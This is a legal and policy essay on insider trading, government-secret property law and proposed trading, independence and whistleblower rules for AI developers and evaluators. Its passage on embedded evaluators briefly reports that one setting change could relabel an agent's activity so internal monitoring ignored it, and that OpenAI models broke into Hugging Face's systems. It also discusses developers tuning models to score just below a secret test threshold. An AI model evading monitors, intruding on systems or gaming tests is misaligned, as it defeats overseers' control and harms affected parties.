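### The effect of Kelly

The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning five months later in *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Allies of New Jersey's governor had cut Fort Lee's access lanes to the George Washington Bridge from three to one to punish the town's mayor for not supporting the governor's reelection. The change caused days of gridlock, and they claimed it was for a traffic study. The Court agreed that they had abused their power but unanimously threw out their fraud convictions. It reasoned that deciding who may use a lane is regulation, and that the officials had not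 tried to take the lanes away from the government. Public employees had spent hours on the scheme, but the Court found that obtaining their labor was not its object.

In January 2021, at the government's request, the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider *Blaszczak* in light of *Kelly*. By then the Justice Department had changed its position. It now said that an agency's confidential information is usually property only if it has "economic value in the hands of the relevant government entity", a test the planned rates did not meet.

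In December 2022 the Second Circuit agreed, again by two votes to one. Judge Amalya Kearse wrote that CMS does not sell anything, and that a leak costs the government no money directly. CMS still controls its rule after a leak and can change, delay or abandon it. The information was therefore neither "property" nor a "thing of value" that anyone could steal from the agency. She reasoned that if changing a regulation by fraud does not take property, learning about one early cannot either.

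The court sent the case back so that prosecutors could drop the fraud and conversion charges. It also threw out the remaining conspiracy convictions because it could not tell whether the jury had based them on a valid theory. It allowed a new trial on those counts, but the trial never took place. In July 2023 the government agreed to drop the case against Blaszczak, Huber and Olan if they stayed out of trouble for three months. It had already had to drop every charge against Worrall, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Drop Charges Against Three in Government Insider Case* (2023). The scheme lasted about five years and will probably result in no convictions.

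### The newspaper and the agency

The result looks odd next to *Carpenter*, the 1987 case in which the Supreme Court treated unpublished Wall Street Journal columns as the newspaper's property. The columnist, R. Foster Winans, had told two stockbrokers what his columns would say before they ran, and the brokers made about $690,000 in four months. The justices split evenly on the securities charges but unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud, even though the Journal had not lost any sales.

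Judge Richard Sullivan, who dissented in 2022, saw no real difference between the Journal's columns and the agency's rates, because in both cases someone trusted with a secret sold it before its owner could publish it. He warned that the ruling lets insiders take secret government information and "sell it to the highest bidders".

Sullivan has a point about control, because the Journal could still change or cancel a column after a leak, just as CMS could change a rate. The better distinction is that the Journal made money by gathering and selling information, and it might lose subscribers if they came to believe its columns were for sale to traders. CMS has no subscribers, and the people who lost money were the investors who traded with the hedge funds. Their losses are a good reason to punish the trades as insider trading, but they do little to show that the rates were government property.

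The majority also accepted that some government secrets are property. It left in place *United States v. Girard*, a 1979 decision about a drug dealer who tried to buy the names of federal informants. Those names had value to the Drug Enforcement Administration because disclosing them could ruin its investigations and endanger the informants.

### Who owns a test result

The same fact about an AI model may therefore be property in one place and not in another. Suppose a developer learns from a private test that its new model is much better at finding software flaws than any competitor's. The developer gives the result to CAISI in confidence. CAISI runs its own test and gets a similar result, and the NSA decides that the model is covered.

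The developer's own copy of its result has commercial value, so it is probably property under *Carpenter*, and an employee who sells it could face a wire fraud charge. The NSA's decision and its timing look much more like the Medicare rates, because they are steps in regulation and the agency could still change either one after a leak.

The copy that the developer gave to CAISI is harder to classify. The developer may keep its rights to a secret it shares in confidence, so prosecutors could try to name the developer, not the government, as the victim. They would have to show that the official deceived the developer, perhaps by promising confidentiality while planning to trade. No court seems to have decided such a case.

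A related prosecution suggests that even detailed plans about particular companies may not count as the government's property. A jury found a woman named Aytes guilty of taking documents from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The documents described how to wind up four banks in a crisis. The trial judge acquitted her despite the verdict, and the government appealed. After *Kelly*, the Justice Department concluded that it could not meaningfully distinguish her case from *Blaszczak* and abandoned the appeal. The charges treated the agency as the victim, so the case did not test what rights the banks might have had.

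CAISI's own test result falls between the developer's result and the NSA's decision. It took work to produce, but so did the Medicare rates, and the court did not think that was enough to make them property. The case for treating the questions in the classified test as property is stronger because, like the informants' names, they lose most of their value to the agency once the wrong person has them. But the court called the informants' names "inherently valuable law enforcement information", and another court might not extend that reasoning to a test. The wire fraud charge against Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid, may raise a similar issue, since military plans resemble informants' names more than payment rates.

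### Learning what an inspector will check

A developer could also use government secrets to prepare for a test. If it learned the NSA's threshold, it could adjust a model to score just below that threshold and avoid a wait of up to 30 days. The accounting firm KPMG did something comparable when its staff obtained secret schedules from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits. The schedules showed which of the firm's audits the board would examine, so KPMG could check its work on those first.

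In March 2019 a jury convicted David Middendorf, a former KPMG partner, and Jeffrey Wada, a former official of the board, over the scheme. In December 2023, a year after the *Blaszczak* ruling, the appeals court let prosecutors drop the fraud charges against them, according to *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* (Rollins, 2023). The SEC had fined KPMG itself $50 million in 2019, partly for altering past audit work after it received the stolen schedules.

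The SEC could do this whether or not the schedules were anyone's property, because it regulates accountants who audit listed companies. Executive Order 14409 gives no agency comparable power over AI developers. If a developer cheated on the classified test, the government could refuse to work with it but would need some other law to impose a fine.

### Liability without property

Several other laws still apply to people who misuse the government's information, even if it is not property.

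| Law | Whom it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) | Officials who trade securities, and people they tip | For a tip, the official must benefit personally |
| The Eddie Murphy rule | Federal employees who trade futures, options or swaps, and people who steal government information to do so | The contract must be one of these |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | People who agree to obstruct a government function by dishonest means | It takes at least two people |
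| Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without authority | It covers disclosure, not an employee's own trades |
| Laws on classified information | People who leak the NSA's tests or threshold | The information must be classified |

Prosecutors used the same conspiracy charge over the leaked cotton reports in *Haas v. Henkel*. In *Blaszczak*, the Second Circuit confirmed that the charge does not depend on whether the leaked information is property, and found enough evidence for a jury to consider the charge again. The charge therefore suits leaks of government decisions well.

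Most of these laws apply to officials, leakers or thieves, but the companies at the August 4 meeting were none of these. The White House invited them and deliberately told them about the framework, so a company that uses the details to plan its next release has not deceived anyone or stolen anything. If an employee of one of these companies bought shares based on what was said at the meeting, the case against him would probably depend on whether he or his employer had promised confidentiality. In the closest parallel to the officials' case, then, the law restricts the official who discloses the information much more than the company that receives it.

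### Political intelligence

Consultants like Blaszczak gather political intelligence, which is information about coming government decisions, for investors or companies. This work is legal, and much of it involves reading public documents carefully and talking to people who understand them.

In February 2012, the Senate voted 60 to 39 for an amendment to the STOCK Act by Charles Grassley that would have required these consultants to register and report their clients, as lobbyists do. House leaders removed the requirement, and the final Act called for a study instead. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2013 that it could not tell how common the sale of political intelligence was, because firms often bundle it with other research and investors seldom base a decision on one piece of information.

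An incident that April showed how hard it can be to tell a tip from good research. Eighteen minutes before the stock market closed, the research firm Height Securities told clients that the government would drop a planned cut in payments to private Medicare insurers. The insurers' shares jumped before the official announcement, which came after the close. The firm had relied partly on an email from a lobbyist who used to work in the Senate. The lobbyist might have learned a secret from an official or drawn a sound conclusion from months of ordinary conversations. Investigators looked into it for years but do not appear to have charged anyone with insider trading.

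The drafting of Executive Order 14409 raises the same difficulty. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order set the limit at 30. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited leading AI executives before it abruptly postponed the event. Some companies evidently knew what was in the draft while they could still influence it.

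Asking developers about a planned rule isn't necessarily improper. Officials who want to know whether a 90-day review would delay security updates need to ask them. But the question reveals the plan. Suppose an official asks a developer's lobbyist whether her company could accept 30 days, and she concludes that the government is about to give up on 90. The official wanted advice and gained nothing personally, so under *Dirks* he has not given an illegal tip. But the lobbyist has learned something that a competitor, or an investor in AI companies, would pay to know.

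A stricter rule might catch more tips, but it would also discourage useful conversations. In a separate opinion in *Blaszczak*, Judge John Walker defended the personal benefit test because it gives analysts and the people they talk to at least some notice of what the law allows. He was discussing corporate insiders, but officials who consult companies about a regulation need that notice too. The test is a reasonable way to decide who committed a crime, but it doesn't address the advantage that people gain by taking part in an innocent conversation.

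### Free speech and the right to petition

Restricting the companies to limit that advantage would meet a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects both free speech and the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", which includes lobbying. A developer cannot argue against a draft without learning roughly what is in it. If developers were barred from planning around what they heard in meetings with officials, they might stay away, and the government would write worse rules. Companies might also feel unable to warn customers about a coming change.

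Registration is a milder measure, but it raises some of the same concerns. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made lobbyists disclose who paid them, largely because members of Congress need to know who is trying to influence them. That reason applies less to a consultant who only asks questions. Her work is closer to a reporter's, and a registration law would have to distinguish the two. The objection is therefore fairly strong against a ban on using what one hears from officials, and weaker but still serious against registration.

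The objection about restricting speech has much less force if the duty to disclose falls on the government. If the White House had posted the framework on August 4, the companies at the meeting could still have made every argument they made in private, and their competitors could have joined in. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for this in September, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy helps the largest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed, The Next Web reports. Publishing a draft as soon as selected companies receive it restricts nobody's speech and removes most of the draft's value as political intelligence.

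The government could publish its meetings too. The White House office that reviews major regulations already lists its meetings with outsiders about them. The Federal Communications Commission requires people who lobby it privately on many pending rules to file a summary of what they said, generally within two business days. The commission's rule puts a small burden on the speaker, so it is more open to the objection based on the right to petition than a list kept by officials. It is also more informative, because a list shows that a company visited but not what it learned.

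Equal publication would still have drawbacks. Officials may speak less freely about a draft that everyone will read, and a company might not explain a weakness in its model if its competitors will read the explanation. The government could deal with the second problem by removing trade secrets from what it publishes. It would also have to keep the NSA's test questions secret, or developers could train their models on them.

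Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Publishing it would let any developer aim just below it, but if only some developers know it, only they can do this. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners does not raise this problem. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does, which would let a hospital or a small security company judge its chances of qualifying before the partners were chosen.

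## What restrictions on AI developers could look like

Even if governments published more of what they tell companies, people at developers and evaluators would still know things the public does not. Ways to limit how they use this knowledge come from separate sources, including company trading policies, auditing rules and proposals for testing AI models. The trading policies mainly address personal profit, while the auditing rules and testing proposals mainly address whether an evaluator's findings deserve trust.

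| Tool | Who it would cover | What it would bar | How a breach would come to light | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and betting ban | Everyone with pre-release access | Bets about the developer and trades in companies its secrets affect | Records from brokers and betting platforms | Small for bets, larger for shares |
| Ownership ban | Lead evaluators and people who decide on releases | Holding shares in the developer or its rivals | Financial disclosures | Lost pay and fewer available experts |
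| Advance clearance | Staff who know about unreleased models | Trades that the company has not approved | Comparing brokers' statements with approvals | Delay, and refusals that give hints |
| Preset share sales | Staff who own the developer's shares | Choosing when to sell | Comparing sales with the written plan | Less control over one's own savings |
| Access logs | Anyone who opens a restricted file | Nothing directly | The log shows who could have known | Staff may fear that logs will expose whistleblowers |
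| Information barriers | Staff who do not need a result for their work | Seeing the result | Logs and interviews | Fewer people can spot a problem |
| Recusal | Evaluators and executives with a financial stake | Taking part in a test or decision | Disclosures and meeting records | Losing someone who knows the subject |
| Waiting periods | People who move between evaluators and developers | Taking certain jobs too soon | New jobs are usually public | Harder recruitment |

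### Bans on bets and trades

A ban on event contracts about one's own employer is probably the least burdensome of these tools, because employees don't need to bet on things like a model's release date to save for retirement. The ban can depend on the subject of the bet, as parts of the House bill on prediction markets do, so enforcing it doesn't require proof of what the bettor knew.

Such a ban would also cover events that a share-trading policy misses. Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Polymarket users could bet on whether it would do so by the end of the year. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reported that a successful one-dollar bet would win 71 cents, implying a probability of about 58%, and advised Anthropic's employees in particular not to bet. An employee who knew the company's timetable could have profited from the contract before the public could buy Anthropic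 shares.

Bans on trading shares are more burdensome, because a general-purpose model can affect dozens of listed companies. Advance clearance is more flexible than a complete ban, but it needs staff. If 5,000 employees each asked to make ten trades a year and each request took 15 minutes, the company would need about seven full-time reviewers. Clearance can also leak secrets. If the company refuses only trades in businesses threatened by its next model, an employee can infer from a refusal that the business is threatened. Refusing trades in whole industries would hide this but would also block many harmless purchases.

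Some companies approve insiders' trades only in short periods after publishing results, when insiders have the least information that the public lacks. This works less well for a developer that always has a stronger model in testing.

### Preset share sales

Rule 10b5-1, another SEC rule, gives employees a way to sell their employer's shares despite knowing its secrets. An employee writes down in advance how many shares she will sell and when, or gives her broker a formula. If she knew nothing material when she adopted the plan, she can still sell under it after learning something material. Most employees must wait 30 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, and directors and senior officers must wait at least 90.

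On July 23, 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering making all its employees sell their shares through such plans after it went public. This would be unusual. 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through preset plans. Anthropic had not made a final decision by then. It reportedly wanted to keep information flowing freely among its staff, whom its chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses at length twice a month. It also wanted to spread out employees' sales, which would put less pressure on the share price.

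Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). It is unclear whether the company adopted the mandatory plans, but it did limit early sales. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes terms that let staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, capped at 10% of the group's restricted holdings. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) gives the offering price as $83, which values those shares at about $26 billion. Other restricted shares become available for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, which describes the company to investors.

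The first day was a fairly good time to let employees sell, because a prospectus must disclose material information about the company. The later dates are riskier, because 76 days is long enough for staff to start using a new model that the public has not heard of. Trading on that knowledge is still illegal after a restriction on sales ends.

A preset plan also gives no protection to someone who adopts it with inside knowledge. In 2021 Terren Peizer, who chaired the health company Ontrak, adopted two plans after learning that it might lose its largest customer, and he started selling his shares almost at once. He avoided losses of more than $12.5 million, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of insider trading.

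The SEC introduced the waiting periods after Peizer's trades, but 30 days may be too short for AI. If Anthropic's shares had been listed in February 2026, an employee could have tried Mythos Preview on February 24, adopted a plan the next day and started trading in late March, before the announcement on April 7. The plan would not have been valid, but a prosecutor would have had to prove what she knew when she adopted it. A six-month wait would make this tactic much less useful. It would also be hard on employees who need money for a house or a medical bill, so a company that imposed it should allow exceptions for emergencies.

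### Access logs and information barriers

A log makes other rules easier to enforce, though it doesn't itself stop anyone from trading. The case against Michele Spagnuolo, for example, relies on Google's internal records. If a log shows that 40 people opened a release schedule before a suspicious bet, an investigator can start with them instead of with several thousand employees. The log won't include anyone who only heard the date in conversation.

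An information barrier reduces the number of people who know a secret. US law requires stockbrokers and investment advisers to have written policies against the misuse of inside information, and banks commonly separate the staff who advise on takeovers from those who trade. Congress could require the same of AI developers. A developer could, for example, tell its sales staff a model's launch date without showing them its unpublished test results.

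Information barriers cause a problem in AI that they do not cause in most banks. An engineer who cannot see a safety test cannot point out flaws in its design or report that she saw the same strange behavior in another model. Preset sales avoid this problem because they restrict how employees sell their shares without limiting what they can know. But they do not cover trades in other companies' shares, so a developer that chose preset sales over barriers would still need a rule on those trades.

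### Standards for outside evaluators

Evaluators have more detailed rules on independence than developers do. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has published a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its main conditions. An evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally be able to examine its inner workings. It should have enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests. It should also decide for itself what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Brundage and colleagues add that payment must not depend on the findings, and that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

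Disclosure helps readers discount a biased finding, but it would not stop an evaluator from trading on an accurate one. A stricter rule would ban evaluators from owning shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the developer, but would let other members of the team keep their shares if they disclose them. They exempt the rest of the team because so many AI experts own shares in leading developers that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors.

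The proposal, published in January 2026, also noted that former employees of private companies could not easily sell their shares at short notice. This excuse is now weaker for former Anthropic employees, although some must wait for sale restrictions to end. Shares held through an index fund remain a harder case, because an auditor could own a small part of several developers without having chosen any of them. The proposal leaves the details of such cases for later work.

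Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, at least until auditors have more clients.

#### Evaluators inside the company

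*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work with much the same access as a developer's own senior safety researchers, usually in the developer's offices. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring ignored it. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

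An evaluator in this position could learn about release plans, failed experiments and security weaknesses unrelated to the assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, logs of what evaluators open, confidentiality agreements and limits on taking copies away. They also suggest that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and perhaps rotate so that nobody grows too close to one developer. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn how the company's systems work.

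Their confidentiality terms also need a promise by evaluators not to trade or bet on anything they learn. Under the reasoning of the judge in Mark Cuban's case, a promise to keep a secret does not forbid trading on it. The added promise would place almost no burden on honest evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer she has assessed, or one of its competitors. An evaluator who hopes for a job might otherwise soften her report. The wait would also let some of her knowledge go out of date before she reached a competitor. US law imposes a one-year wait on certain senior bank examiners before they can work for a bank they supervised. A waiting period in an evaluator's contract may be harder to enforce in California, which voids most agreements that bar people from taking a job, so legislators might have to create it by statute.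 Brundage and colleagues would apply waiting periods to moves in both directions, but would let people who have recently left a developer do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead.

### Outside testing required by law

Most of these terms are voluntary, but legislators have begun to regulate outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several new laws and bills. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state certify evaluators that show expertise and independence, but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the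 Commerce Department.

Amodei has proposed going further. In September he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, desks and company laptops, as Charnock and colleagues describe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar commitment. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers. It would also let the government block risky training, and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

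Most of the tools above stop individuals from exploiting what a company knows, but the proposed wait would stop the company itself from using its pre-release access for its most valuable purpose. Amodei's reason for the wait is safety, not fairness to competitors, so the case for it does not depend on the doubtful idea that a developer owes its rivals a share in its discoveries.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance by making them too expensive for new competitors. If hosting evaluators cost $20 million a year, a startup with annual revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that, according to Dina, it had in the first half of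 2026.

This is a good argument for exempting small developers, as the Illinois law does, but a less convincing one against outside testing of the largest. The wait of 60 to 90 days would also place the greatest burden on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. But if every leading developer had to wait, the rule might help preserve their current ranking, so its effect on competition is hard to predict.

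Kalkar and colleagues worry about a different kind of capture, in which developers control the people who are supposed to check them. A developer usually decides which evaluators to invite and often pays for their work. They recommend separating funding from evaluation, for example by having developers contribute to a fund that someone else distributes. They also report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun to threaten embedded evaluators' independence.

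Amodei's terms for publication would let a developer remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or someone else's property, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But an unfavorable finding is often commercially sensitive too. Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose a partial solution, letting the evaluator state publicly whether the removed material affects the report's conclusions.

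### The incentive not to test

A developer may prefer not to learn of bad results if it would have to act on them or pay for them. US patent law creates a similar incentive. Courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, and some technology companies have told their engineers not to read patents.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modeled whether companies should have to disclose the risks they know about. In their model, mandatory disclosure benefits customers, but companies do more research into risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Which rule is better depends on how much research companies would give up if disclosure were mandatory.

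Liability for known faults can discourage a developer from testing its models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious fault. A $1 million test would let the developer repair the fault before it did $40 million of damage to the company's business. The test prevents $4 million in damage on average, so it is worth running. Now suppose the law makes the developer pay $60 million for any fault it knew about, even if it made repairs. The test would then add $6 million in expected liability, and the developer would be better off skipping it.

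If the law also imposes the $60 million for faults that the developer should have found, skipping the test no longer avoids the payment, so the test is once again worth running. Requiring tests, as Illinois will require audits, has a similar effect. Legislators should therefore be wary of any rule that punishes developers only for the faults they know about and not for those they should have found.

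The same incentive can affect what developers write down and show to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues note that courts or opposing lawyers may be able to get board minutes and incident reports more easily once a developer has shared them with an evaluator, which makes developers reluctant to provide them. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to respond to legal demands for documents. They also suggest a safe harbor, a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed limits. Because the safe harbor protects only the evaluator, it would do little to reduce the developer's own fear of lawsuits.

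Restrictions on personal trading are much less likely to discourage testing. If a developer's engineers can't buy shares for a few weeks because of a test result, the restriction mainly affects them, and the company can still use the result to improve its model. This is a strong practical reason to begin with limits on individuals.

### Secrecy and warnings

Rules that protect secrets can also protect wrongdoing. The fraud behind *Dirks v. SEC* took place at Equity Funding, an insurance group. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former insider, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets and that regulators had done nothing when employees complained. Dirks interviewed people at the company and urged the Wall Street Journal to report the story, but the reporter he spoke to declined to write it for fear of a libel suit.

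Dirks also told clients and other investors what he was finding. Neither he nor his firm owned Equity Funding shares, but some of the people he spoke to sold more than $16 million worth. The price fell from $26 to less than $15 in about two weeks. The stock exchange then halted trading, and state officials uncovered the fraud. The SEC acknowledged that Dirks had helped expose it, but censured him for passing on inside information.

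The Supreme Court overturned the censure by six votes to three. Secrist had wanted to expose the fraud and had gained nothing personally, so Dirks could not be liable for repeating what Secrist told him. Justice Blackmun fairly objected in dissent that good motives did not help the investors who had bought shares from Dirks's clients. A better rule would have let Secrist tell Dirks, and Dirks tell the authorities and the press, without letting anyone sell in the meantime.

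#### The dismissals at OpenAI

*Dirks* protects people from insider trading charges but doesn't stop their employers from firing them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, it also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

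The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. The accounts could both be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose more than he is allowed to, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI could help settle the question by letting someone independent examine the evidence and publish their conclusion.

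The dispute may matter for embedded evaluators whichever side is right. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to learn from conversations with staff, who may mention worries they have not raised with management, but also warn that employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present. After the dismissals, a cautious employee might well tell an evaluator only what is already in the documents.

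#### What whistleblower laws protect

Existing laws protect some warnings but leave large gaps. SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. A person whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. The law also protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor. But a model can be dangerous without any securities violation, for example if the developer has told its shareholders the truth about the risk.

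California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, deals with AI more directly. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

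This protection may not cover an engineer in another department, or a safety researcher whose concern falls short of catastrophe. The law also protects disclosures only to certain recipients, including the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Private evaluators are not on the list, so SB 53 would not obviously protect an employee who told METR about a serious danger.

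A bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover a wider range of AI dangers and security flaws, but it too concentrates on reports to government or within the company. Legislators could also protect reports to certified evaluators, perhaps using California's new certification system. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential and promise not to trade on what it heard. Employees could then tell someone who understands the technology, without leading to trades like those of Dirks's clients, who sold their shares after hearing what he knew.
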